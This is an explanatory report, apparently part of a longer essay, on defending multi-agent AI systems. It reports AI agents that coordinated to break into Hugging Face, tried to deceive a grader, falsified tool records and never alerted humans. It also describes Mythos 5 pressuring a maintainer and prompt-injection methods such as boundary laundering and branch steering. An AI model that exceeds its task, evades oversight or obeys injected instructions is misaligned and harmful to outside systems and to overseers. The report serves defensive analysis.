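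Attackers who can't get the defenders' model may still succeed by practising on a different one. In experiments from *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, an attacker who had to guess the manager's model, the voting rule and the honest agents' answers succeeded about half the time against teams that chose the highest-scoring answer. Knowing all three raised the rate to at least 90 per cent, but the experiments don't show how much of the increase came from knowing the model.

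According to Tom's Hardware, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that one kind of attack extracted hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stopped working after the researchers told the companies. The attack is weaker evidence about a vote among agents, because it exploited a similarity in how the three companies handle hidden reasoning and didn't depend on the models making the same misjudgement.

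An attacker who can keep trying needs only some attacks to transfer. If half of the attacks that work on the attacker's model also work on the company's, at least one of ten submissions will almost certainly succeed. If only one in a hundred transfers, the chance is about 10 per cent. Running a different model from the attacker's therefore protects the company well only if very few attacks transfer, and there is little reason to expect that of models that share as many errors as those in the earlier studies.

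### What defenders get from open and hosted models

Defenders can download open models too. They can adapt the models to their own systems and run them without sending private data to a provider, and nobody else can change or withdraw their copies. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

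Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is an objection to assuming that equal access brings equal benefit. Releasing a model openly sets *m* to 1 only if both sides start using it equally quickly, and a hospital that takes a year to start gains nothing in the meantime.

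Hosted models give defenders a different advantage. A provider can monitor for misuse, investigate it and ban the accounts involved, and Anthropic says it has often done this within two hours of a distillation campaign starting. A provider can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare, and on the 2026 estimates defenders have roughly four to seven months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Defenders without early access must wait for the open version, as attackers do.

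Monitoring can also block honest users. Anthropic reports that its filter against distillation wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand requests. A hosted model may also refuse to analyse an attack for a security team because the request looks like part of one.

A provider can correct most of these mistakes by restoring an account, tightening a filter or withdrawing a model. If an open-weight model is found to be dangerously good at hacking a month after its release, its developer can take down the download page, but everyone who already has the file can keep running it.

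## Recorded failures: majority attacks on blockchains and AI agents acting together

Blockchains are the only systems that have relied on a majority of computing power to protect large sums of money for years, and attackers have broken several of the smaller ones. AI agents have a much shorter record, but since late 2025 developers and investigators have described several cases in which agents worked together against outsiders, none of which required a majority of compute.

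### Renting a majority

Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016, had only a few per cent of Ethereum's computing power by 2020, and the same graphics cards could mine both. On 31 July 2020, an attacker rented enough power to outpace Ethereum Classic's honest miners and spent about twelve hours building a secret chain. Meanwhile, the attacker deposited coins at an exchange, OKEx, traded them and withdrew the proceeds. The secret chain then replaced more than 3,000 public blocks, and the deposits disappeared from the record. Bitquery, a blockchain analysis company, estimated that the attacker paid $192,000 for the computing power and spent $5.6 million worth of coins twice, about 29 times the cost of the attack. Two more attacks followed within a month.

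Bitcoin Gold, which split from Bitcoin in 2017 so that people could mine it with graphics cards, was attacked in the same way. An attacker took as much as $18 million from exchanges in May 2018. In January 2020, somebody rewrote the chain twice and double-spent about $72,000 of coins. James Lovejoy, a researcher at MIT, estimated that renting the computing power cost about $1,700 per attack. The attacker also collected block rewards worth about as much, so the attacks may have cost almost nothing.

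The attackers' weight in these attacks came from real work, but honest miners no longer did most of it, so the second of the five conditions failed.

Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, partly because there isn't enough suitable hardware to rent. Bitcoin miners use chips built for its puzzle, and an attacker would need more of them than all the honest miners run. The chips are nearly worthless for anything else, so a miner who destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also destroy the value of their own machines. An attacker who rents graphics cards for twelve hours doesn't risk that loss.

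AI chips resemble the graphics cards more than Bitcoin's chips, because they are easy to rent and as useful after an attack as before. A small online service that weighted its agents' votes by compute would therefore be about as exposed to a majority attack as Ethereum Classic was.

### Owners and pool operators

Bitcoin's computing power has many owners, but few people direct it. Most miners join pools, which combine their work and share the rewards so that each miner gets a steadier income. The pool's operator usually decides what goes into the blocks.

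In June 2014 the mining pool GHash.io reached about half of Bitcoin's computing power and, by some estimates, briefly held more than half. There is no record that it used this power to reverse payments. Some miners moved to other pools, and the operator promised to stay below 40 per cent. The miners could leave quickly because they owned their machines, and they had a reason to because they owned bitcoins or hoped to earn them.

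They also knew about the danger because anyone could estimate a pool's share of mining power by counting the blocks it found, but there is no such public count for agent compute.

Mining has since become concentrated again. In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together often found about half of all blocks. The developer 0xB10C had reported in 2024 that several smaller pools seemed to be working from the same proposed blocks as AntPool. Counting pools by name would therefore have overestimated the number of independent parties.

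### The dispute over Monero

Monero's developers chose a mining puzzle that suits ordinary computer processors so that makers of special chips couldn't dominate mining. In 2025 Qubic, a separate blockchain project, paid people in its own coin to mine Monero through its pool. On 12 August it announced that it had a majority of Monero's computing power, after its version of Monero's chain replaced six blocks.

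A miner with a third of the mining power sometimes gets six blocks ahead by luck, so replacing six blocks doesn't prove a majority. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) reconstructed which blocks Qubic had found. It put Qubic's share at 23 to 34 per cent while Qubic appeared to be withholding blocks, and found no sustained majority. But in September Qubic's chain replaced 18 blocks and removed more than a hundred payments from the record. Monero recipients normally have to wait only ten blocks before spending a payment.

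The evidence fits Qubic having a third of the computing power better than it fits Qubic having a majority. In that case, most of the computing power was honest and this still wasn't enough to protect recent payments. For anyone who relies on a bare majority, that is more worrying than an attack by a miner with a majority would be.

The Qubic case also weakened the argument that miners protect a coin because they are paid in it. According to the same study, Qubic probably earned less Monero by withholding blocks than it would have by mining honestly. Qubic paid its miners in another coin, so they had less reason to care about the loss. An operator of AI agents might similarly accept a loss in one system to gain something outside it.

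### An attack by one developer's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched all of them, so all of their compute would count as honest if judged by who owned it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

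The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, some that were stuck on impossible tasks began leaving messages in an internal service that supplied software to all of them. About 1,200 agents used this message board, mostly to look for a way to pass tasks they couldn't solve. On 10 July, one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online. The next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

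By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The attack had mostly ended before anyone stopped it. A large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

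### How many of the agents turned?

The proportion that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All the agents launched (tens of thousands) | At most a few per cent |
| Those that used the message board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Those already on the board for at least four hours when the attack began (533) | More than 90% |

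Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and the company from earlier sections drew ten of them at random. The chance of getting four or more attackers, too many for its quorum of seven, would be about one in 4,000. If the company instead drew its ten from the 533 agents in the last row, it would almost certainly get at least four attackers.

The company's own vote would probably look more like the second draw, because all ten of its agents face the same proposal at the same time. OpenAI's agents didn't turn at random either. Only 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also joined more often when OpenAI let them work for longer. An average over all the tasks would have hidden these differences.

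About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. But most copies of the research model may never have seen the board, so the incident doesn't show that every copy would have joined.

### A mistake that 1,200 agents failed to correct

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. They could have submitted the codes and passed, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its code improperly.

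OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that grader. The fourth condition requires that agents not share errors like this one. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the error, so even a very large group can keep a false belief when its members have read the same source and none of them can test it.

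The third condition, that agents stay honest, also failed. In the transcripts, many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But these objections rarely changed what the group did. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

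The fifth condition failed because the agents never voted on the attack. One agent found the credentials, and a few others found ways into the servers. The thousands of agents that never visited the board had no chance to outvote them, and the agent that refused to join could not stop them.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

Deposits like those in Olas deter only participants that care about their own losses. On the message board, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One coordinator told other agents to recruit volunteers with little working time left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises.

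This was less generous than it sounds, since many volunteers had concluded that they would fail anyway. Still, it shows that a penalty designed for a selfish participant may not deter an agent that expects to fail anyway or has been trained to help a team. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents.

The attackers also organised themselves quite well, appointing owners for shared work and letting members veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys and signed some of their messages. As in honest systems, the signatures helped them tell who had sent a message, but not whether the plan was acceptable.

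About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent's tools had done. The false records the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Still, an auditor who relies on such records, as in the experiment by Laws and colleagues, needs to collect them somewhere the agents can't reach.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under suspicion, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts because reading them would have taken people far too long. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. They saw no evidence that it was deliberately lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

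### What was unusual about the test

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and without the second model that reviews risky actions in some OpenAI products. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, says the models also refused fewer hacking requests than usual. OpenAI says the research model, which drove most of the attack, was for internal use only.

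By OpenAI's figures, these conditions mattered a great deal. When it later tested its models with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are preliminary results from the company responsible for the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven attackers in a test of this size, and a single agent was enough to find the credentials.

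Some monitoring was on, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Agents had used the same internal service to exchange messages in May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. New agents had begun exchanging messages by the next day.

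OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By then, agents running a different internal model had found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the service. Shutting down the earlier agents would therefore not have been enough, because what they had learned was still available to others.

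### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be persistent, and messages from other agents. It also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents increasingly shared information they weren't supposed to, and that training had rewarded this. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the training, which their agreement with OpenAI excluded, so this explanation still rests on the company's own analysis.

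Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the scoring was probably one of the causes. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, he and two colleagues found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so an agent that couldn't solve its task lost nothing by trying to cheat. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation.

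The accounts also differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives the same explanation. The outside investigators think most were looking for information about the grader. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent were classified as mainly wanting to understand the grader, and about 30 per cent as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely, and many agents mentioned both aims.

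Other incidents have been reported. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested risky models in an insecure environment and ignored warnings. According to SGGP, the state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27. Financiarul, citing Fortune, puts the total across leading developers at more than 100. Neither figure shows how often many agents acted together.

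### Did the agents persuade one another?

Anderson argues that the incident shows how copies of a model can all start misbehaving together. The agents seem to have misbehaved in a particular situation, when they were desperate for a score and saw a way to get it, whereas many discussions of AI risk imagine a model that pursues a hidden goal wherever it runs. Anderson warns that copies in the same situation are likely to react the same way, so a large group could suddenly start misbehaving even if no member had planned anything.

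He describes two ways this could happen. Agents may pass a bad idea to one another, as in the laboratory studies of infectious prompts. Or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, may affect many agents separately. A filter on messages could stop the first but not the second.

The evidence from July fits both. Participation in the attack among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours after one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The agents learned of this through messages, so the board clearly mattered. But of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 97 showed interest in the grader, while only 25 cited an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping the group. Most seem to have already had the motive and joined when they learned of an opportunity.

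Anderson similarly notes, against his own argument, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have gathered agents inclined to misbehave rather than corrupting well-behaved ones. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others, which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

Either way, the company can't rely on the previous day's count of malicious agents. If it allows for three malicious agents in ten because it has never seen more than one, a new situation that turns all ten malicious will immediately exceed the limit.

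Anderson's prediction that groups of rogue agents will develop more ambitious goals over time has less support. He reasons that agents with bigger aims need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. But he acknowledges that the agents in July never seemed to pursue more than a passing score.

### A similar case at another developer

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had misbehaved during hacking tests. As Anderson recounts, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Copies of the model in separate tests also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

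Anderson considers this incident less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and his account doesn't say what proportion of the agents took part. As at OpenAI, the agents didn't stay honest. The incident is useful mainly because another developer made the model and a government body ran the test, so the problem isn't confined to one company's training or one faulty test. The borrowed accounts are also relevant to the first condition, that nobody can fake weight.

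### Honest servers working for attackers

The agents in these tests acted against the wishes of the people running them, whereas those in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did what their users wanted. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions.

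The group had Claude divide each attack into small tasks that looked harmless, then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude. The group also told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing.

Anthropic was honest and controlled the model, and the attackers used only a small fraction of the compute Anthropic devoted to Claude. If honest customers used nearly all of the rest, an honest majority of compute existed throughout the attack. That majority did not protect the victims, because the copies of Claude working for honest customers were not involved in the attack and could not detect it. Only Anthropic could see all of the group's activity, and it eventually detected the campaign and banned the accounts.

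## Defences that check results and limit permissions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a majority. Some defences use ordinary software to check what agents produce or restrict what agents can do. They don't depend on an honest majority, because the software works the same way however many of the agents are malicious or mistaken, but people still have to trust the software and whoever wrote its rules.

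### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an agent claims to have found two numbers whose product is a given very large number, a single multiplication shows whether the claim is true, however many agents vote the other way.

A program can completely check part of the company's decision about its database. Suppose the company's policy allows only 40 machines to connect to the customer database, and an agent proposes a rule that also lets in a thief's machine. The company could test the rule by trying to connect from 1,000 random internet addresses. IPv4, the older addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so only about one in four million such tests would catch the thief's address. A program that compares the rule with the list of 40 machines covers every address and always catches it.

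That comparison is a very simple formal proof. For more complicated claims, such as that a program never reveals a password, an agent can write a proof and a small program called a proof checker can verify each step. It doesn't matter if the agent is malicious, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. But the company has to trust the checker and state the right claim. For example, if one of the 40 machines belongs to a contractor who left last year, a rule can match the policy and still let a thief in. Most of the effort goes into writing precise claims, which is slow and takes skill.

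Tests need less preparation, since the company can run the change on a copy of its servers and see what happens. But tests miss anything they don't cover, and an agent that can read or edit them can write a change that passes without being safe. The company should keep its tests where its agents can't reach them, since OpenAI's agents spent days trying to learn how their grader worked.

### When one honest checker is enough

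If checking takes too much work for everyone to do every time, one participant can do it for the rest. Several payment systems built on the Ethereum blockchain work this way. An operator processes a batch of payments, publishes the result and the data behind it, and locks up a deposit. For a set period, typically about a week, anyone can rerun the batch and dispute the result. If nobody disputes it, the result becomes final.

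Suppose the batch took a trillion steps of computation and a checker gets a different result. Rerunning every step would take too much computation for the referee, a program on the main blockchain. Instead, the operator and the checker each publish a hash of the computer's memory as it stood halfway through. If the hashes match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part this way, and after 40 rounds only one step is left. The referee runs that step and takes the deposit of whichever party got it wrong. This evidence of an error is called a fraud proof.

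The design rests on the one-honest-checker assumption, which is that one honest participant who can show an error is enough to get a false result rejected. If nine of ten checkers are malicious, the honest one can still do this. The other nine also can't block a correct result, because they would have to point to a wrong step and there isn't one. If they tried, they would only delay the result and lose their deposits. The compromised validator in an earlier section could block a correct result because it had a veto.

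The honest checker must have the data, be online during the week, and get its message to the referee in time. Somebody with a majority on the main blockchain could keep the message out until the deadline, so the system still needs an honest majority there. Checkers also need a reason to check, because if operators never cheat, nobody earns anything by catching them. If ten checkers each look at a random 5 per cent of batches, about 60 per cent go unchecked.

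Applying this to AI agents is harder. The operator and the checker must get identical results from identical inputs, but models often randomise their output, and different chips can round numbers differently. If engineers fix both problems, a fraud proof can show that an operator ran the wrong model or altered its answer, but, like the fraud proofs in Olas, it can't show that the right model gave a bad answer.

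A single agent can still overrule the other nine if it has evidence that a program can check. For example, it might name an address that the new rule allows but company policy forbids, which the program could confirm immediately. If the agent only thinks that a new supplier looks fraudulent, no program can quickly check whether it is right. At least one agent also has to notice the problem. If ten agents each miss a danger 20 per cent of the time, they would all miss it in about one in ten million cases if their errors were independent, but in one in ten cases with the common cause from the earlier example.

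### Calculating with a dishonest majority

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. For example, hospitals could study their combined patient records this way. The strongest versions protect an honest hospital even if all the others are malicious and working together.

Fernando, Gelles and colleagues, in *Maliciously Secure Massively Parallel Computation for All-but-One Corruptions*, describe the usual method:

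1. Each party commits to its data, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope that nobody else can open and whose contents the party can't change.
2. The parties jointly choose the random numbers that the calculation needs, so that nobody can pick convenient ones.
3. Each party attaches a proof to every message, showing that it followed the rules but revealing nothing about its data.

A party that breaks the rules can't produce a valid proof, so the others notice. The parties have to trust the mathematics behind the cryptography and, in many versions, a list of everyone's public keys. Each party also has to prove every message to all the others, which means 9,999 recipients per message in a cluster of 10,000 machines. Fernando and colleagues designed a more efficient method for large clusters, but proved that any such method needs unusually strong assumptions. Theirs relies on an idealised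 hash function.

Even the strongest version can't guarantee that the calculation finishes, because a malicious party can stop sending messages. It can't guarantee fairness either, since a malicious party may learn the result and quit before the others learn it. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that this problem is unavoidable, using the example of two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. If one quits, the other has to settle on a result alone. Before the first message, the results they would settle on match only half of the time, and after the last they always match. Some message in between must therefore make a match noticeably more likely, and a party that can predict the outcome at that point can quit if it dislikes it. With *r* rounds of messages, one of the parties can always bias the coin by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*, so adding rounds can reduce the bias but not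 remove it.

With an honest majority, the remaining parties can finish the calculation if others quit. Cryptography alone can provide privacy and a correct result, and the honest majority adds completion and fairness.

The company could use this method to count its agents' votes. Nine malicious agents couldn't forge the tenth agent's vote or falsify the count, although they could stop it from finishing. They could still win nine to one by all voting for the harmful change. The method correctly counts whatever votes the agents cast, including one from an honest agent that misread the rule. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that the threat models of this kind of cryptography don't cover agents talking in ordinary language.

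### One email, step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind researchers, protects an agent from instructions hidden in the material it reads. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an email task. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to use a different address.

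1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns a document name and an address. This model is quarantined, which means that it can't use any tools.
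4. The software labels both values with where they came from and who may read them, and it carries the labels over to anything calculated from them.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks the recipient against a policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it asks the user or refuses.

In 2023, Willison proposed separating the planning model from the quarantined model. Separation stops the attacker from adding a step, such as forwarding the whole mailbox, because the planning model never reads the attacker's text. But it doesn't stop the quarantined model from returning the attacker's address, so CaMeL added the labels and policies.

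This protection holds even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model, but the rest of the system has to be trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's first message as a gap. If the user pastes in a stranger's text, the planning model may take it as an instruction. A planning model that turns malicious by itself, as OpenAI's agents did, can write a harmful program, and then only the policies can block it.

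### Security and usefulness in tests

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in what the agents read. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, the lowest rate in the comparison, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks without attacks, while the competing defence completed 59.

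Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched off and then on. The attack column combines both models and counts only completed runs:

| CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| On | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

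Separating the two models seems to have stopped most of the attacks. About two thirds of them needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. The policies stopped the last few attacks but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. With the policies on, both models tested completed exactly 18 tasks, which suggests that the policies limited the number and that a better model wouldn't help much. The attacks weren't tailored to CaMeL, so a determined attacker might do better.

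Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's labelling. If a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL misses this leak because it labels only the values that the program changes. To prevent such leaks, they designed a programming language, LLMbda, and verified its security guarantees with a proof checker. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

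Both attacks hit the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had replaced. The agent used a command that marks untrusted data as trusted. Without that command, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that depended on a file. If a user wants an agent to do whatever a document says, tracking where the data came from doesn't separate good documents from bad ones.

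### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL checks each action as it runs the plan, whereas *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any action takes place. The software turns the planning model's program into a map of every path the program could take, and a standard tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan.

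The rules can cover the order of events. One rule requires the agent to request human approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and another requires it to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The researchers wrote seven such rules and an unsafe plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. In another test, a user in a hurry told the agent to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan.

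The company could similarly require a backup, a test and a person's approval before any change to its servers. As written, though, CaMeLoT's approval rule checks only that the agent has asked for approval, so the tool that disconnects the computer would have to wait for the answer. CaMeLoT can't check facts that become known only when the plan runs. It could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Its maps include some paths that a plan could never take, so it may reject safe plans.

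Planning in advance is harder when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because it can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for many possible screens. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The best models kept up to 57 per cent of their usual performance.

An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan but can influence which one the agent takes. The researchers call this branch steering and demonstrated it with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, which the agent clicked because its plan included dismissing cookie notices. A plan for reviewing the database rule has the same weakness. If the plan is to approve the rule when the quarantined model classifies it as safe, the attacker only has to make that model misclassify it.

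### Messages between agents

Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect a team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a manager agent could call on a database agent and a messaging agent, all three running CaMeL. They asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

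The database agent and the manager both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. But the manager then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, read the hidden instruction and emailed the details to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with a source of untrusted data can fail this way.

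The defence multi-CaMeL splits each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which it can't read. The software tracks the data with labels that travel with it, and rejects any request whose instructions depend on something an agent has read through a tool. An infectious prompt that arrives as data therefore can't become an instruction to the next agent.

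The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, and most of the successful attacks were against two older models, so the test gives little evidence of how much the newest models benefit.

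On another benchmark, for managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These figures don't include the effect of policies, which the researchers left out of all their tests.

Multi-CaMeL works for teams in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. A malicious manager can still give harmful orders, because the agents below treat it as their user. The company's ten agents are equals that read each other's comments. The researchers leave that arrangement to future work, but the same principle would suggest passing comments as data, so that no agent's planning model reads them.

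### Limits on access, speed and irreversible actions

A cruder defence is to give each agent only the access its job requires, which security engineers call least privilege. The ten agents need to read proposals and vote. If a separate program installs approved changes, no agent needs the administrator's password, and an attacker who takes over an agent gains a vote but no access to the servers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want designers to build in such restrictions from the start, following computer security's move towards denying access by default.

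Restrictions make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Permissions can also be too broad. For example, permission to edit connection rules allows harmful edits as well as useful ones. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, warn that traditional access controls may not cope with agents' changing behaviour.

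Limits on spending and speed reduce the damage an agent can do with access it needs. If the company's agents can spend at most $500 a day and somebody reviews the accounts every three days, they can waste no more than $1,500 between reviews. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because with a separate limit for each, ten agents could waste $15,000, and an attacker who could register more agents could raise the total further. The company also has to set the limit above what it spends on its busiest normal day, which leaves room for theft on quiet days.

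A delay gives people time to cancel an action they can't undo, such as deleting old backups. If monitoring has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a harmful request each hour, a 24-hour delay raises the chance of catching it to about 92 per cent. Without monitoring, the delay achieves nothing. Because delays also hold up urgent repairs, the company might apply them only to actions that destroy data or send it outside the company.

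A person can approve the most dangerous actions, but Willison worries that users who tire of constant requests will say yes to everything. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that an attacker could submit a request on a Friday to a system that approves anything left unanswered for two hours. Their list of threats, produced partly with AI, describes possible attacks rather than recorded ones. The company can simply treat an unanswered request as refused. Nichols and colleagues similarly recommend that agents fail into a known safe state.

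### If all ten agents are wrong

Suppose all ten agents approve a harmful change. Each measure stops some of the possible damage:

| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check against a policy | A rule that admits a machine not on the list | A harmful change the policy doesn't cover |
| Fraud proof from an outside checker | A false report of what the agents' model decided | A bad decision by the right model |
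| Secure computation | A forged count | Ten wrong votes |
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Hidden text that makes an agent take an unplanned action | Hidden text that makes a harmful rule look safe |
| Check of the whole plan | Installing a change without the required steps | A careless test or approval |
| Least privilege | Changes to systems the agents can't reach | Misuse of access they need |
| Spending and speed limits | Losses above the limit | Losses below it |
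| Delay | An irreversible action that somebody notices in time | One that nobody notices |

Suppose the thief has hacked a partner firm's machine that is on the company's list. A proposal to let that machine read customer records looks normal, so all ten agents approve it and the automatic check passes. If the database releases at most 1,000 records an hour to outside machines, copying a million records takes about six weeks. If someone reviews the connections every week, the thief gets at most 168,000 records before the first review. The reviewer then has to recognise that something is wrong, even though the requests come from an approved machine under a rule that passed every check.

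## Defences based on identity, secrets and different models

When a thief's agents run the same model as the company's, the company can't tell them apart by how well they reason or write. It needs something the thief can't download, such as a signing key, a long record of good work or a deposit the thief wouldn't want to lose. It can also have several different models review each proposal, since a thief who has found one model's weakness may not have found the others'.

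### One vote per person

An open system can give every agent an identifier traceable to whoever is responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends allowing at most one root credential per person and letting other agents see when several agents belong to the same person. An agent that registered dozens of identities to praise its own work would then gain nothing, because the others could see that all the praise came from one source.

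Counting people instead of agents can greatly change a vote. On Moltbook, the researcher who said he had registered a million agents would have had one vote in about 17,000, instead of about 60 per cent of the votes.

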